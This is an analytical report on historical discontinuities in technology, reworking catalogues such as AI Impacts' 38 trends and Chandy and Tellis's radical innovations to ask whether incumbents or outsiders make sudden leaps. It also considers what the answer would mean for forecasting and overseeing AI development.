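# Outsiders, Incumbents and Sudden Leaps in Capability: What the Historical Record Implies for AI

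## What counts as a leap, an outsider and a new approach

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, and the organisations that already lead a field make most of them. Occasionally, performance jumps far ahead of its earlier trend. Economists and historians of technology disagree about whether such jumps come from established leaders who extend the method they already use or from outsiders who bring in a different one. The management scholar James Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, finds that the economist Joseph Schumpeter took both views, crediting entrepreneurs in 1912 but coming to stress large enterprises by 1942.

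The answer matters for AI because a few companies train the most capable models. Forecasters extrapolate largely from those companies' spending and test results, and proposals for oversight mostly concern the developers of the largest systems. This focus is sound if leaders make nearly all the leaps by scaling up their methods, but if outsiders make many of them, the forecasts rest on the wrong trend and the oversight would cover the wrong developers.

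In *Foom and Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds an extreme version of the second view. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace today's, and guesses that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of work in three years. *AI 2027*, a scenario built on the present approach, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

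### Leaps, faster growth and disruption

A leap, or discontinuity, is a jump in some measure of performance well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which progress has run at 2 units a year and the last reading, five years ago, was 600. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the leap is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a leap of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything above that as large. A leap is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood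 of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years, which is below the ten-year threshold.

The size of a leap depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear drop in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

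A faster growth rate is different from a leap. Suppose progress quickens from 2 units a year to 10 and stays there. After one year the measure is only four years ahead of the old trend, but after a decade it is 40 years ahead. Something like this happened to book production in Western Europe, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Sparse records can make faster growth look like a leap. If progress quickened to 10 units a year, as above, a historian with one reading every five years would see a 20-year leap. AI Impacts handles this by counting one surprise as a leap and starting a new, steeper trend only after two in a row.

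Writers on AI sometimes define a leap differently. *Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who counts progress as continuous if very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI. In his example, AI that could produce 50 per cent growth in GDP arrives before AI that could produce 100 per cent, probably by years. Progress that is continuous in this sense could still be fast enough to overwhelm a regulator.

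Commercial disruption is separate from both. Verhoeven, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *More or the same?*, surveyed 4,407 articles on exceptional innovations and found that scholars use "radical", "breakthrough", "discontinuous" and "disruptive" almost interchangeably. Of 60 highly cited papers, 12 gave no definition. They propose using "radical" for a completely new technological principle, "breakthrough" for an exceptional rise in performance, "discontinuous" for the effect on incumbents' knowledge and resources, and "disruptive" for cases where incumbents also lose much of their market. A leap in AI Impacts' sense is therefore a breakthrough in theirs. Utterback defines discontinuous change differently, as change that sweeps away much of a firm's investment in skills, designs and plant. Two authors' counts of discontinuities may therefore not be comparable, because one may count rises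 in performance and the other losses of know-how.

Utterback borrows two terms from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson to describe how a change affects know-how. A change is competence-destroying if it makes the leaders' expertise obsolete, as quartz did to mechanical watchmaking. It is competence-enhancing if it builds on that expertise, as the turbofan built on earlier jet engines. Which term applies can depend on the firm. Goodyear and Firestone saw radial tyres as a threat to the tyres they already sold, while Michelin saw a larger market.

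### New approaches and scaling

A new approach, or paradigm, is based on a different core principle from the method in use. Scaling means increasing the size, funding, data or computing power of an existing approach.

New approaches often start out worse than what they later replace. The first working portable digital camera, built in the second half of the 1970s, had a resolution of 0.01 megapixels and a shutter speed of 23 seconds, and digital cameras won a dominant market share only after 2000. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) describes the usual course as two S-shaped curves. The new technology starts below the old one, improves faster and at some point overtakes it. Makers of the old technology sometimes redouble their efforts in the meantime and achieve a short-lived improvement. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that a minor refinement, made long after the new principle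 appeared, may be what finally lifts performance. The organisation that makes this refinement may not be the one that had the idea.

Size alone can also produce a leap. The steamship *Great Eastern* was so much bigger than earlier ships that AI Impacts credits it with about 400 years of progress in tonnage, if earlier growth was exponential. If growth instead followed a steeper curve, which also fits the record, the figure drops to 11 or 13 years.

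Approaches can be new to different degrees. Smartphones combined existing processors, batteries and wireless parts in a new arrangement but introduced no new principle. Verhoeven and colleagues call this architectural novelty and argue that it reaches the market within years, while a new principle typically takes decades. Large language models are a new approach compared with earlier language software, but a large extension of an old one compared with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), treats these as two sizes of novelty. The transformer, the network design behind large language models, is nine years old, and deep learning is sixteen. Alexander applies the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has, so he expects the next change of the smaller size in nine years and the next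 of the larger size in sixteen. A base rate for "new approaches" therefore means little unless its author specifies the size.

### Who is an outsider

People use "outsider" to mean an organisation that comes from another industry or scientific field, one that did not make the previous generation of the technology, or one that is small or poorly funded. Many organisations are outsiders in one sense but not in another. For the second sense, this report's terms are "incumbent" for an organisation that made the previous generation and "entrant" for one that did not, whatever its size.

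Whether IBM was an outsider to the typewriter industry depends on the test. In the early 1930s it was a large maker of punched-card machines and sold no typewriters. According to IBM, it entered the business in 1933 by buying the production facilities of Electromatic Typewriters, which had sold an electric machine since 1929. IBM spent $1 million on a redesign and on service centres, and released its own model in 1935. Utterback calls IBM an outsider because none of the large manual typewriter firms switched successfully to electric machines. IBM was not an outsider by size, and its status by industry is arguable because it already sold machines to offices.

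The same invention can count as an incumbent's by one test and an outsider's by another. Chandy and Tellis credit the electric typewriter to the Blickensderfer company in 1902. The machine failed commercially at a time when many offices had no electricity in the daytime. Blickensderfer already sold manual typewriters, which makes it an incumbent by the production test, but its factory employed only about 200 people. In Chandy and Tellis's sample of radical innovations, 11 per cent came from large entrants and 17 per cent from small or medium-sized incumbents, so classifying by size instead of incumbency would give a different answer in 28 per cent of cases.

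Each test suits a different purpose. A forecaster who extrapolates from the leading AI labs needs the production test, because any entrant lies outside the trend. Size matters more to a regulator who finds developers by their spending. A telecoms giant training its first language model would be easy to notice, even though it is an entrant. A start-up founded by former staff of a leading lab is much easier to miss, although its founders are insiders.

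More than one person or organisation can be responsible for an advance. The originator first shows it, the scaler makes it large and practical, and the leader is the one ahead afterwards. In the case of dry copying, the originator was an outsider on every test, but the eventual leader was an incumbent. Chester Carlson, an independent inventor, thought of the process and built a primitive prototype, which Kodak and other large firms declined to develop. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, took it on. In 1946 Haloid, a medium-sized firm that already made photographic copiers, agreed to pay part of the cost, and in 1948 the US Signal Corps added $120,000. Haloid brought out its copier in 1951 and later renamed itself Xerox.

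Computer processors show the opposite pattern. IBM originated RISC, a simpler and faster processor design, and by Utterback's account its laboratory work was years ahead of everyone else's. But Sun Microsystems, a much younger company, brought a RISC workstation to market three years before IBM did. Whether this advance is credited to IBM or Sun depends on whether one counts originators or market leaders.

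### Four combinations

Who makes an advance and how they make it are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | New approach | Scaling an existing approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent** | Seiko, a dominant maker of mechanical watches, introduced the first analogue quartz watch in 1969 | Established cement makers adopted Edison's long kiln, which used their existing know-how to make far more cement |
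| **Outsider** | Makers of machine-made ice displaced the firms that harvested natural ice | IBM, new to typewriters, bought an existing electric design and put money, engineering and a service network behind it |

The popular story includes only two of these cases, the outsider with a new approach and the incumbent who scales the old one. Chandy and Tellis call it the "incumbent's curse". In this story, an entrepreneur invents something radical, and the incumbents are indifferent or hostile. The entrepreneur struggles to raise money, overthrows them, and in time resists the next invention just as they did. Chandy and Tellis quote a newspaper's history of typewriters in which leadership passes from Remington to Underwood, IBM, Wang and Microsoft, and no leader ever pioneers the next stage. The IBM machine in that list is the 1961 Selectric, which replaced type bars with a ball of characters.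 By then IBM had been selling electric typewriters for 26 years. By the production test, the Selectric was an incumbent's new mechanism, like Seiko's watch.

The two neglected combinations both matter for AI. Even if language models give way to something else, a leading lab may find the replacement before an outsider does. A newcomer with enough money could also overtake the leaders without any new idea.

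### Shares and rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases counted as comparable. Much of the argument over AI is about which cases belong in that set. AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Chandy and Tellis drew on consumer durables and office products in categories that sold more than a million units in 1994, so their reference class consists mostly of successes and leaves out most outsiders who tried and failed. Toasters and ballpoint pens also have little in common with AI models, so anyone who applies such a rate to AI has to argue that the cases are comparable.

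Even after people agree on a class, "how often do leaps come from outsiders?" can mean two things. Take an invented industry with 10 incumbents, 1,000 outsiders and 10 leaps over some period, 6 of them by outsiders. The outsiders' share of leaps is 60 per cent. Yet the average incumbent produced 4/10 = 0.4 leaps and the average outsider 6/1,000 = 0.006, so an incumbent was about 67 times as productive. The two results fit together because there are 100 times as many outsiders:

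(outsiders' leaps ÷ incumbents' leaps) = (0.006 ÷ 0.4) × (1,000 ÷ 10) = 1.5

The first figure is the probability that a leap came from an outsider, and the second is the probability that a particular outsider will produce a leap. An observer who watches only the 10 incumbents will miss most leaps, but will almost certainly see none by watching a single outsider instead.

Firms with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42 per cent of the radical innovations that Chandy and Tellis studied. But such firms never made up more than 0.25 per cent of American manufacturers in the period the two researchers checked, so large firms introduced hundreds of times as many per firm as smaller ones. That ratio overstates the large firms' advantage, because the census includes every small manufacturer, and most of them surely never attempted a radical product. The number of outsiders who are really trying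 is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the invented industry had 10,000 outsiders, they would still make 60 per cent of the leaps, but the rate for each would fall to 0.0006.

Leaps can also be counted per dollar of research spending. Suppose each of the 10 incumbents spends $1 billion on research and each of the 1,000 outsiders spends $5 million. The incumbents then produce 0.4 leaps per billion dollars and the outsiders 1.2. On those figures, a funder would back outsiders, but a regulator with ten inspectors would still send them all to the incumbents, because the average incumbent produces more leaps than the average outsider.

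## Catalogues of sudden jumps in technology, and who made them

AI Impacts tried to estimate how common sudden leaps are by looking for them in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps. Its researchers wanted to judge how suddenly AI might advance. They did not analyse who made the leaps, so studying the role of outsiders means going through the cases again.

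### How AI Impacts searched

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions for technologies or trends that might have jumped. Some were replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project was offering between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. A suggestion generally became a case study only if they could find data, and about fifty suggestions were still pending when AI Impacts described the method in December 2019.

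There are many ways to measure any technology. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from raw cotton, these include the weight of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, and the number of injuries. AI Impacts chose measures that people plausibly cared about and that had usable records. It excluded measures that someone could construct just to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

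For each record in a trend, the researchers then asked what someone who knew only the earlier records would have expected. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had some other shape. They calculated the earlier rate as the average yearly gain between two past records, without fitting a curve.

Superconductors make a good worked example. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) when physicists discovered the effect in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K. In 1987 a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, YBCO for short, reached 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats the records up to 1986 as a straight line, so the calculation runs:

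earlier rate = (35 − 4.2) ÷ (1986 − 1911) = 0.41 K a year

jump = 93 − 35 = 58 K

size of the leap = (58 ÷ 0.41) − 1 year elapsed ≈ 140 years

Whether the 58 K rise counts as a leap depends heavily on the rate of progress used for comparison. From 1986 onwards the record rose by an average of 5.7 K a year, and at that rate 58 K is only about nine years of progress, too little to count. AI Impacts uses the slower rate because nobody in 1987 had yet seen the faster one continue.

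The new idea behind YBCO came from Bednorz and Müller, who in 1986 found the first superconductor in its copper-oxide family, when the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. They won a Nobel Prize for it. But their material was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and the earlier records were uneven, so AI Impacts does not count it as a robust leap. AI Impacts instead credits the large leap to the researchers who later found YBCO.

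The researchers had no complete record of the world's largest ship over time, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4 per cent bigger than the largest of those warships, so the two trends cannot have differed much.

### What the catalogue contains

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one leap of ten years or more. AI Impacts counted 88 leaps and traced them to 63 events, since one event can move several trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic raised the speed records for both passengers and weapons. Only 20 of the 88 leaps passed the robustness test, and 14 of those, produced by ten events, were larger than 100 years.

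Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was a leap that failed the test. It was so much faster than the first that the formula gives 1,465 years of progress, but AI Impacts attributes the gain to chance and to a crew that now knew where it was going.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, the project's write-up, Katja Grace (2020) puts the rate of large, robust leaps at about 0.1 per cent per trend per year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a leap in a decade and a little under 10 per cent in a century.

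The 0.1 per cent is an average of the separate trends' rates, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Suppose one trend covers 100 years, another covers 9,900, and each contains one leap. Their yearly rates are 1 per cent and about 0.01 per cent, which average about 0.5 per cent. Pooled, though, the trends have two leaps in 10,000 years, a rate of 0.02 per cent. AI Impacts also gets about 0.02 per cent when it pools all its trends this way. Neither the averaged nor the pooled figure is clearly better, because many of the pooled years are ancient and have hardly any data, so a leap in them would be hard to detect.

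Large, robust leaps are rare, but on average they accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend, and for 38 per cent in trends that had at least one. A forecaster who ignores leaps will therefore be right in nearly every year but may miss a seventh of the improvement.

These rates are upper bounds because of how AI Impacts picked its trends, although its short data series may lower them slightly by missing leaps outside the period it studied. Grace came to think that leaps were more common than expected, partly because the researchers kept finding them where they had not been looking.

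Most leaps occurred in measures that were not the main point of the product. AI Impacts calls the size of a ship or the height of a tower a "product feature", something useful that is not the target of most of the effort. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 leaps each, counting the less robust leaps, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that measured something closer to a product's purpose had a leap of more than 100 years.

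One possible explanation is that when many people compete on a measure, they use up the easy gains as they go. Atlantic liners fit this explanation, since shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and progress came mostly in small steps. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, crossing times fell from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the explanation. It also found no ten-year leap in computer chess or in the results of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and people competed directly in both areas.

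Leaps often coincided with a change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of the 15 at least one such change came at the same time as a leap. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain in the record went from 16 miles per hour to 129. If the link is real, people should expect more fast progress after a leap. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. It is also uncertain because the leap and the change of rate come from the same few data points, so one unusual record can produce both.

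### A second estimate, and the replies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to estimate how often an ordinary technology has a leap. Sempere wanted a prior, a starting probability to use before considering anything particular to a given technology.

Sempere took 50 technologies, including aviation, condoms, furniture and the portable gas stove, from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't looking for leaps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 probably had a leap somewhere in their history, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50, or 24 per cent, had a leap that Sempere called big. Sempere assumed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. That leaves four out of 50, or 8 per cent, which Sempere rounded to 10.

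To estimate the timing, Sempere counted the years from the start of each technology, or from 1750 if it was older, to its first big leap. The count excludes printing because its leap came three centuries before 1750. The other eleven waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, so a technology that has a leap at all has roughly a 1 per cent chance of it in any year. Multiplying this by the 0.10 probability that a technology has a leap at all gives 0.001, or 0.1 per cent a year.

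This matches Grace's figure but only weakly confirms it. The one-third is a guess about how AI Impacts would have judged cases it had mostly not studied, and Sempere counted whole technologies while AI Impacts counted single measures. Sempere also acknowledges assuming a constant yearly chance. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust leap and, if there is one, a 2 per cent chance each year, or 0.6 per cent a year overall. Sempere based the increase on forecasting experience, not a calculation.

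A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists. Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' cases, and three of the eight had leaps, all of them large and robust. On that evidence, an estimate of one-third is about right or slightly low. But the researcher also pointed out that "robotics" covers many possible measures, so the chance of a leap in any single measure is much smaller than the chance of one somewhere in the field.

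Other replies pointed out that the 24 per cent is the chance of a big leap at some time in a technology's history. A leap just when AI reaches human level is a much narrower event, so somebody could accept the 24 per cent and still give that event 5 per cent or less. The same critic disputed several of Sempere's cases. Petroleum use, for instance, rose sharply after about 1850, but hardly anyone had been trying to maximise it, so the rise is weak evidence about fields where many people are trying to improve the same measure. Another disputed case was the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, which was at first slower and less reliable than the type it later replaced.

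Sempere's higher figure for AI partly reflected GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One reader objected that OpenAI had seen its models improve predictably with size and had paid for a bigger one. A sudden rise in spending can produce a leap, but forecasters can track spending, so such a leap is easier to anticipate than one caused by a new technique. Another reader replied that GPT-3 might have been on trend at predicting text but well ahead of it at some other skill, such as writing code. The base rate for a single measure understates the chance of a leap on at least one of many. If 50 independent measures each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a leap in a year, the chance that at least one jumps is about 5 per cent.

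A more basic criticism of both studies is that, with enough archival work, somebody can usually find a measure on which a development looks smooth. Large ships developed gradually in Europe but arrived suddenly for Tokugawa Japan. The critic would rather ask whether governments and other large groups had time to react. Sempere answered that the 50 judgements had not smoothed away any jumps. Radar, for example, went through several versions during the Second World War, but it improved so fast that Sempere counted it as a big leap anyway. The criticism still seems right for anyone worried about being caught unprepared, since gradual progress that only specialists see does not help others prepare.

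Some critics go further and reject trend lines as evidence. They argue that someone in the early twentieth century could have estimated how powerful a nuclear weapon might be by comparing the mass of a uranium atom with the masses of the lighter atoms it splits into, but not by studying the history of chemical explosives.

### How steady progress produces a jump

Two of the ten leaps, the transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile, happened because a technology that had been improving for years suddenly became usable for a new purpose.

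Aeroplanes became faster and flew further after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, but passenger liners held the Atlantic speed record until planes could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been at most six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a sudden jump. Planes were much faster by the time they had the range. In June 1919 the British airmen Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at 106 knots, about four times the liners' speed.

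The size of such a leap follows from three quantities. Let S be the old method's record, s its yearly improvement, and V the speed of the rival when it can first do the job. Then

leap in years = (V − S) ÷ s − years since the last record

The liners' record, set in 1909, was about 26 knots. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend, which implies that the ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year, since (106 − 26) ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350. The gap between V and S widens while the rival is improving faster but is still unusable, so the longer it takes to reach the threshold, the bigger the leap.

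A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts, so it can reach a distant target only if it is moving very fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile with range R needs a horizontal speed of √(gR ÷ 2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, that is about 6,900 knots. Dodge (2025) defines an intercontinental missile as one that flies more than 5,500 kilometres, for which the formula gives about 10,000 knots. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' records was by a Lockheed Constellation, a propeller aircraft, in 1945, at 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to beat the record many times over.

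AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 travelled at about 10,000 knots, a leap equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts was unsure of the speed, but calculated that the leap would be smaller than 100 years only if the missile had travelled at under 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

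Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could have predicted this leap, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and physics fixed the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. Someone who followed only the transatlantic record would have had no warning.

This works only if the observer knows which rival to watch and what it still lacks. The telegraph is a fairly good third example, since it already worked on land and the obstacle was making a cable long and sound enough to cross the ocean. YBCO had no such history, because theory had seemed to rule it out until the year before. Nuclear weapons involve a different kind of threshold. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so there are no weaker bombs below that mass whose improvement anyone could track. Grace leaves open how common the pattern is.

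### Who made the ten leaps

The coding in the following table is this report's own, not AI Impacts'. Each row uses the production test, treating the previous record-holder as the earlier generation and every entrant as an outsider. The approach column also compares each case with the previous record-holder. Question marks show doubtful cases, and the figures in brackets are the sizes of the jumps in years, from AI Impacts.

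| Leap | Made by | Position | Approach | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC (over 1,000) | The Egyptian king's builders | Incumbent? | New? | Egyptian crown |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (about 400) | Isambard Kingdom Brunel | Incumbent | Existing | Private shareholders |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 (2,085) | Cyrus Field's company | Outsider | New | Private investors, with navy ships |
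| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 (1,335) | Field and new partners | Incumbent? | Existing | Private investors |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (227) | Krupp | Incumbent? | Existing | German state |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 (351) | Alcock and Brown, with the aircraft maker Vickers | Outsider? | New | Vickers, plus a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (over 100) | Othmar Ammann | Incumbent | Existing? | Public authority |
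| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (about 7,000) | The Manhattan Project | Outsider? | New | US government |
| R-7 missile, 1957 (about 500) | Sergei Korolev's design bureau | Outsider? | New | Soviet state |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 (140) | University physicists in Texas and Alabama | Incumbent? | Existing? | Public research grants? |

By this coding, outsiders made four of the ten leaps and incumbents made six. Only the classifications of Brunel, Ammann and Field are reasonably secure. Brunel had already designed large steamships, and Ammann was an established bridge engineer. Field had made his money in the paper trade and had no background in telegraphs or shipping.

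Field was also behind the second cable, which makes him an incumbent in 1866. But the first cable had worked for only about a month, and ships had carried all the messages for the eight years since, so one could equally compare the second cable with ships, which would make him an outsider. Krupp, the leading German gun maker, built the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Whether Krupp was an incumbent depends on which earlier altitude record is used. Grace gives it as about one mile, by another German gun, but AI Impacts' own altitude table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres (about 4.5 miles) in 1803, and Krupp had nothing to do with that balloon. Djoser's pyramid is also hard to classify, because Egyptian kings had already built large mud-brick tombs, but the tallest earlier structure in the data was a temple platform in Mesopotamia.

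The flight and the missile are doubtful cases because their makers were already established in related technology. Vickers was new to carrying people across the Atlantic but not to building aircraft. Korolev's bureau had built shorter-range rockets, and the website New Space Economy traces the R-7 to the German V-2. The physicists who conceived nuclear weapons had not worked in the explosives industry, but the US government already bought and used bombs, and the explosives manufacturer DuPont built the plutonium plant. The university groups that found YBCO were experienced in superconductivity and were extending a year-old discovery. If Bednorz and Müller get the credit instead, it goes to two oxide specialists who had moved away from conventional alloys but worked for IBM.

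The total moves a good deal when these cases change sides:

| Coding | Leaps by outsiders, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| As in the table above | 4 |
| Compare the flight with earlier aircraft, and the R-7 with earlier rockets | 2 |
| Also treat the US government as an established weapons maker | 1 |
| Return to 4, and credit Bednorz and Müller with the superconductor | 5 |
| Also compare the 1866 cable with ships | 6 |
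| Also compare the Paris Gun with balloons, and Djoser with Mesopotamian building | 8 |

The range of one to eight is too wide to establish from this catalogue how often leaps come from outsiders. Even if every case were certain, four outsiders in a random sample of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. These ten are not a random sample, and four of the cases are about speed across the Atlantic.

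All four outsiders in the original coding had a new approach, but the coding rule nearly guarantees that, because an aeroplane that beats ships is unlikely to come from a shipping line. Under the alternative rule, which compares the flight with earlier aircraft, an established manufacturer extended its own technology until it could cross the ocean. Both descriptions are accurate, and they suggest looking at the leaders of neighbouring fields as well as at unknown newcomers when trying to anticipate a leap.

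The funding column is less ambiguous. Governments or public bodies paid for five of the ten leaps, and probably for most of the work on YBCO. Private investors and companies paid for the other four. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. No leap on the list came from a lone inventor with little money, as dry copying did from Chester Carlson. The small university groups behind YBCO come closest. This is partly because of the measures AI Impacts picked, since some of them, such as the length of the world's longest bridge, are expensive to advance.

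Those who made a leap often gained little from it. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss until its owners sold it, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. The first transatlantic cable was so slow that a ship would have delivered any message over about 1,400 words sooner. The R-7 missile cut the flight from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but according to New Space Economy it could take up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, and better designs soon replaced it.

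## Counts of who introduced radical innovations

The ten large leaps in AI Impacts' catalogue are too few, and too hard to classify, to show how often outsiders make them. Management researchers have assembled larger sets of radical innovations and recorded what kind of firm introduced each one. Because they counted radical innovations rather than jumps in a measured trend, most of their cases are new approaches and few come from scaling alone. Entrants introduced from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of the innovations, depending on the set of cases.

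### Forty-six cases from earlier studies

Utterback pooled 46 innovations, some from his own research and the rest from other researchers' studies. Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel had studied seven technologies that threatened established industries, including the diesel locomotive and the jet engine. Anderson and Tushman had covered cement, bottle-making and minicomputers, and Utterback had worked on steel, carpets and tyre cord. He recorded whether each innovation came mainly from an established competitor or from a firm new to the industry. He left a few unclassified, mostly because no industry had existed before them.

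Utterback consistently credits entrants with 27 of the 46 innovations, but his figures for established firms vary. His text gives 12, his summary table adds up to 14, and a recount of his list of cases, where he marked each innovation separately, gives 15, with four unclassified. (The recount treats vinyl, which has a stray letter E beside it, as an entrant's innovation, because his totals add up only that way.) Entrants therefore introduced 59 per cent of all the innovations, or 64 per cent of the 42 that Utterback classified. He puts the established firms' share at about a quarter, but on his list it is a third.

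The result depends heavily on whether an innovation destroyed or enhanced the leaders' know-how. Of the 29 competence-destroying innovations, 23 came from entrants and four from established firms. Of the 17 competence-enhancing ones, four came from entrants, while Utterback counts ten as coming from inside the industry in his text and 11 in his list. Excluding unclassified cases, entrants made 85 per cent of the competence-destroying innovations and 27 per cent of the competence-enhancing ones.

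Utterback also looked at whether the product was assembled from parts, like a car, or made in bulk, like glass or steel, and at whether the innovation enlarged the market or replaced something customers already bought. He expected entrants to do best when the product was assembled and the innovation enlarged the market and destroyed incumbents' competence. The table below sorts his list by how many of these three features each innovation had.

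| Features that favour entrants | From entrants | From established firms | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Utterback reports that chance alone would produce such a strong pattern less than one time in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the cases are a fair sample and that whoever classified them did not know how each one turned out. Utterback knew the outcomes, and someone who knows that the incumbents lost is more likely to describe their skills as obsolete. He doubted that a larger and more representative sample would show such a perfect split.

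The total also depends on which studies Utterback pooled. Six of Cooper and Schendel's seven cases are on the list, and entrants introduced all six, as one might expect from a study of industries under threat. Cement and glass, by contrast, supply 13 of the 46 cases and nine of the 15 that came from established firms. Without them, entrants would have introduced 24 of the 30 classified innovations, or 80 per cent. If Utterback had included a few more industries like cement and glass, established firms might have introduced more of the innovations than entrants did.

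Many of the entrants were not small. Utterback counts General Motors as new to locomotives and Corning, a glass company, as new to optical fibres. He also credits the transistor to an entrant, although it came from Bell Labs, whose parent company AT&T already made vacuum tubes.

### Products chosen by rule

Chandy and Tellis objected that the evidence for the incumbent's curse came from case studies and convenience samples (cases that happened to be at hand). They named Utterback's work as an example of a convenience sample and set out explicit rules for choosing their own cases.

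They started from 49 categories of consumer durables and office products, and used histories and old trade periodicals to pick out the 93 most significant innovations since 1850. Three academics who had published on innovation then scored each one from 1 to 9 on how far its core technology differed from the previous generation's and on how much more it offered customers. An innovation counted as radical if it averaged at least 5 on both measures. One of the two authors and nine assistants spent four years collecting information about the firms, and accepted a fact only if at least two published sources confirmed it. They found reliable data for 64 of the 93 innovations, of which 53 were radical.

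Chandy and Tellis credit the firm that first sold the product and classify it by the production test. For the six innovations that had no earlier product to replace, they used whatever had met the need before, such as a human answering service for the telephone answering machine.

Entrants introduced 28 of the 53 radical innovations (53 per cent) and incumbents introduced 25 (47 per cent), a difference that is not statistically significant. The entrants' share was 73 per cent before the Second World War (22 of 30) and 26 per cent afterwards (6 of 23). If both groups were random samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 88 per cent in the earlier period and from 10 to 48 per cent in the later one. These ranges do not overlap, so the fall is probably real for products of this kind.

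Large firms' share of the innovations rose in the same way, from 17 per cent in the earlier period to 74 per cent in the later one. Their 42 per cent over the whole period is not strictly comparable with their tiny share of American manufacturers, because the 42 per cent also covers foreign firms and innovations from before 1909.

Chandy and Tellis regressed the radicalness scores of all 64 innovations on incumbency, firm size, date and country, and found that incumbents' innovations were no less radical than entrants'. The scores of large firms' innovations rose over time relative to those of smaller firms. The regression explains only about a fifth of the variation in the scores, so it is a poor guide to the radicalness of any single product.

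The two authors expected entrants to matter much more in the United States, where venture capital was easier to find. They conclude that outsiders account for "many more innovations" there than in other countries, but the gap in their figures is small. Entrants introduced 55 per cent of the American innovations and 50 per cent of the foreign ones.

The entrants' share of 53 per cent over the whole period is uncertain because 29 innovations without reliable data were left out. Small firms that failed long ago leave few records, so the missing cases probably include a larger share of entrants than the cases counted. Assuming all 29 were radical, the figure would rise to 70 per cent if they all came from entrants and fall to 34 per cent if they all came from incumbents. Both extremes are unlikely.

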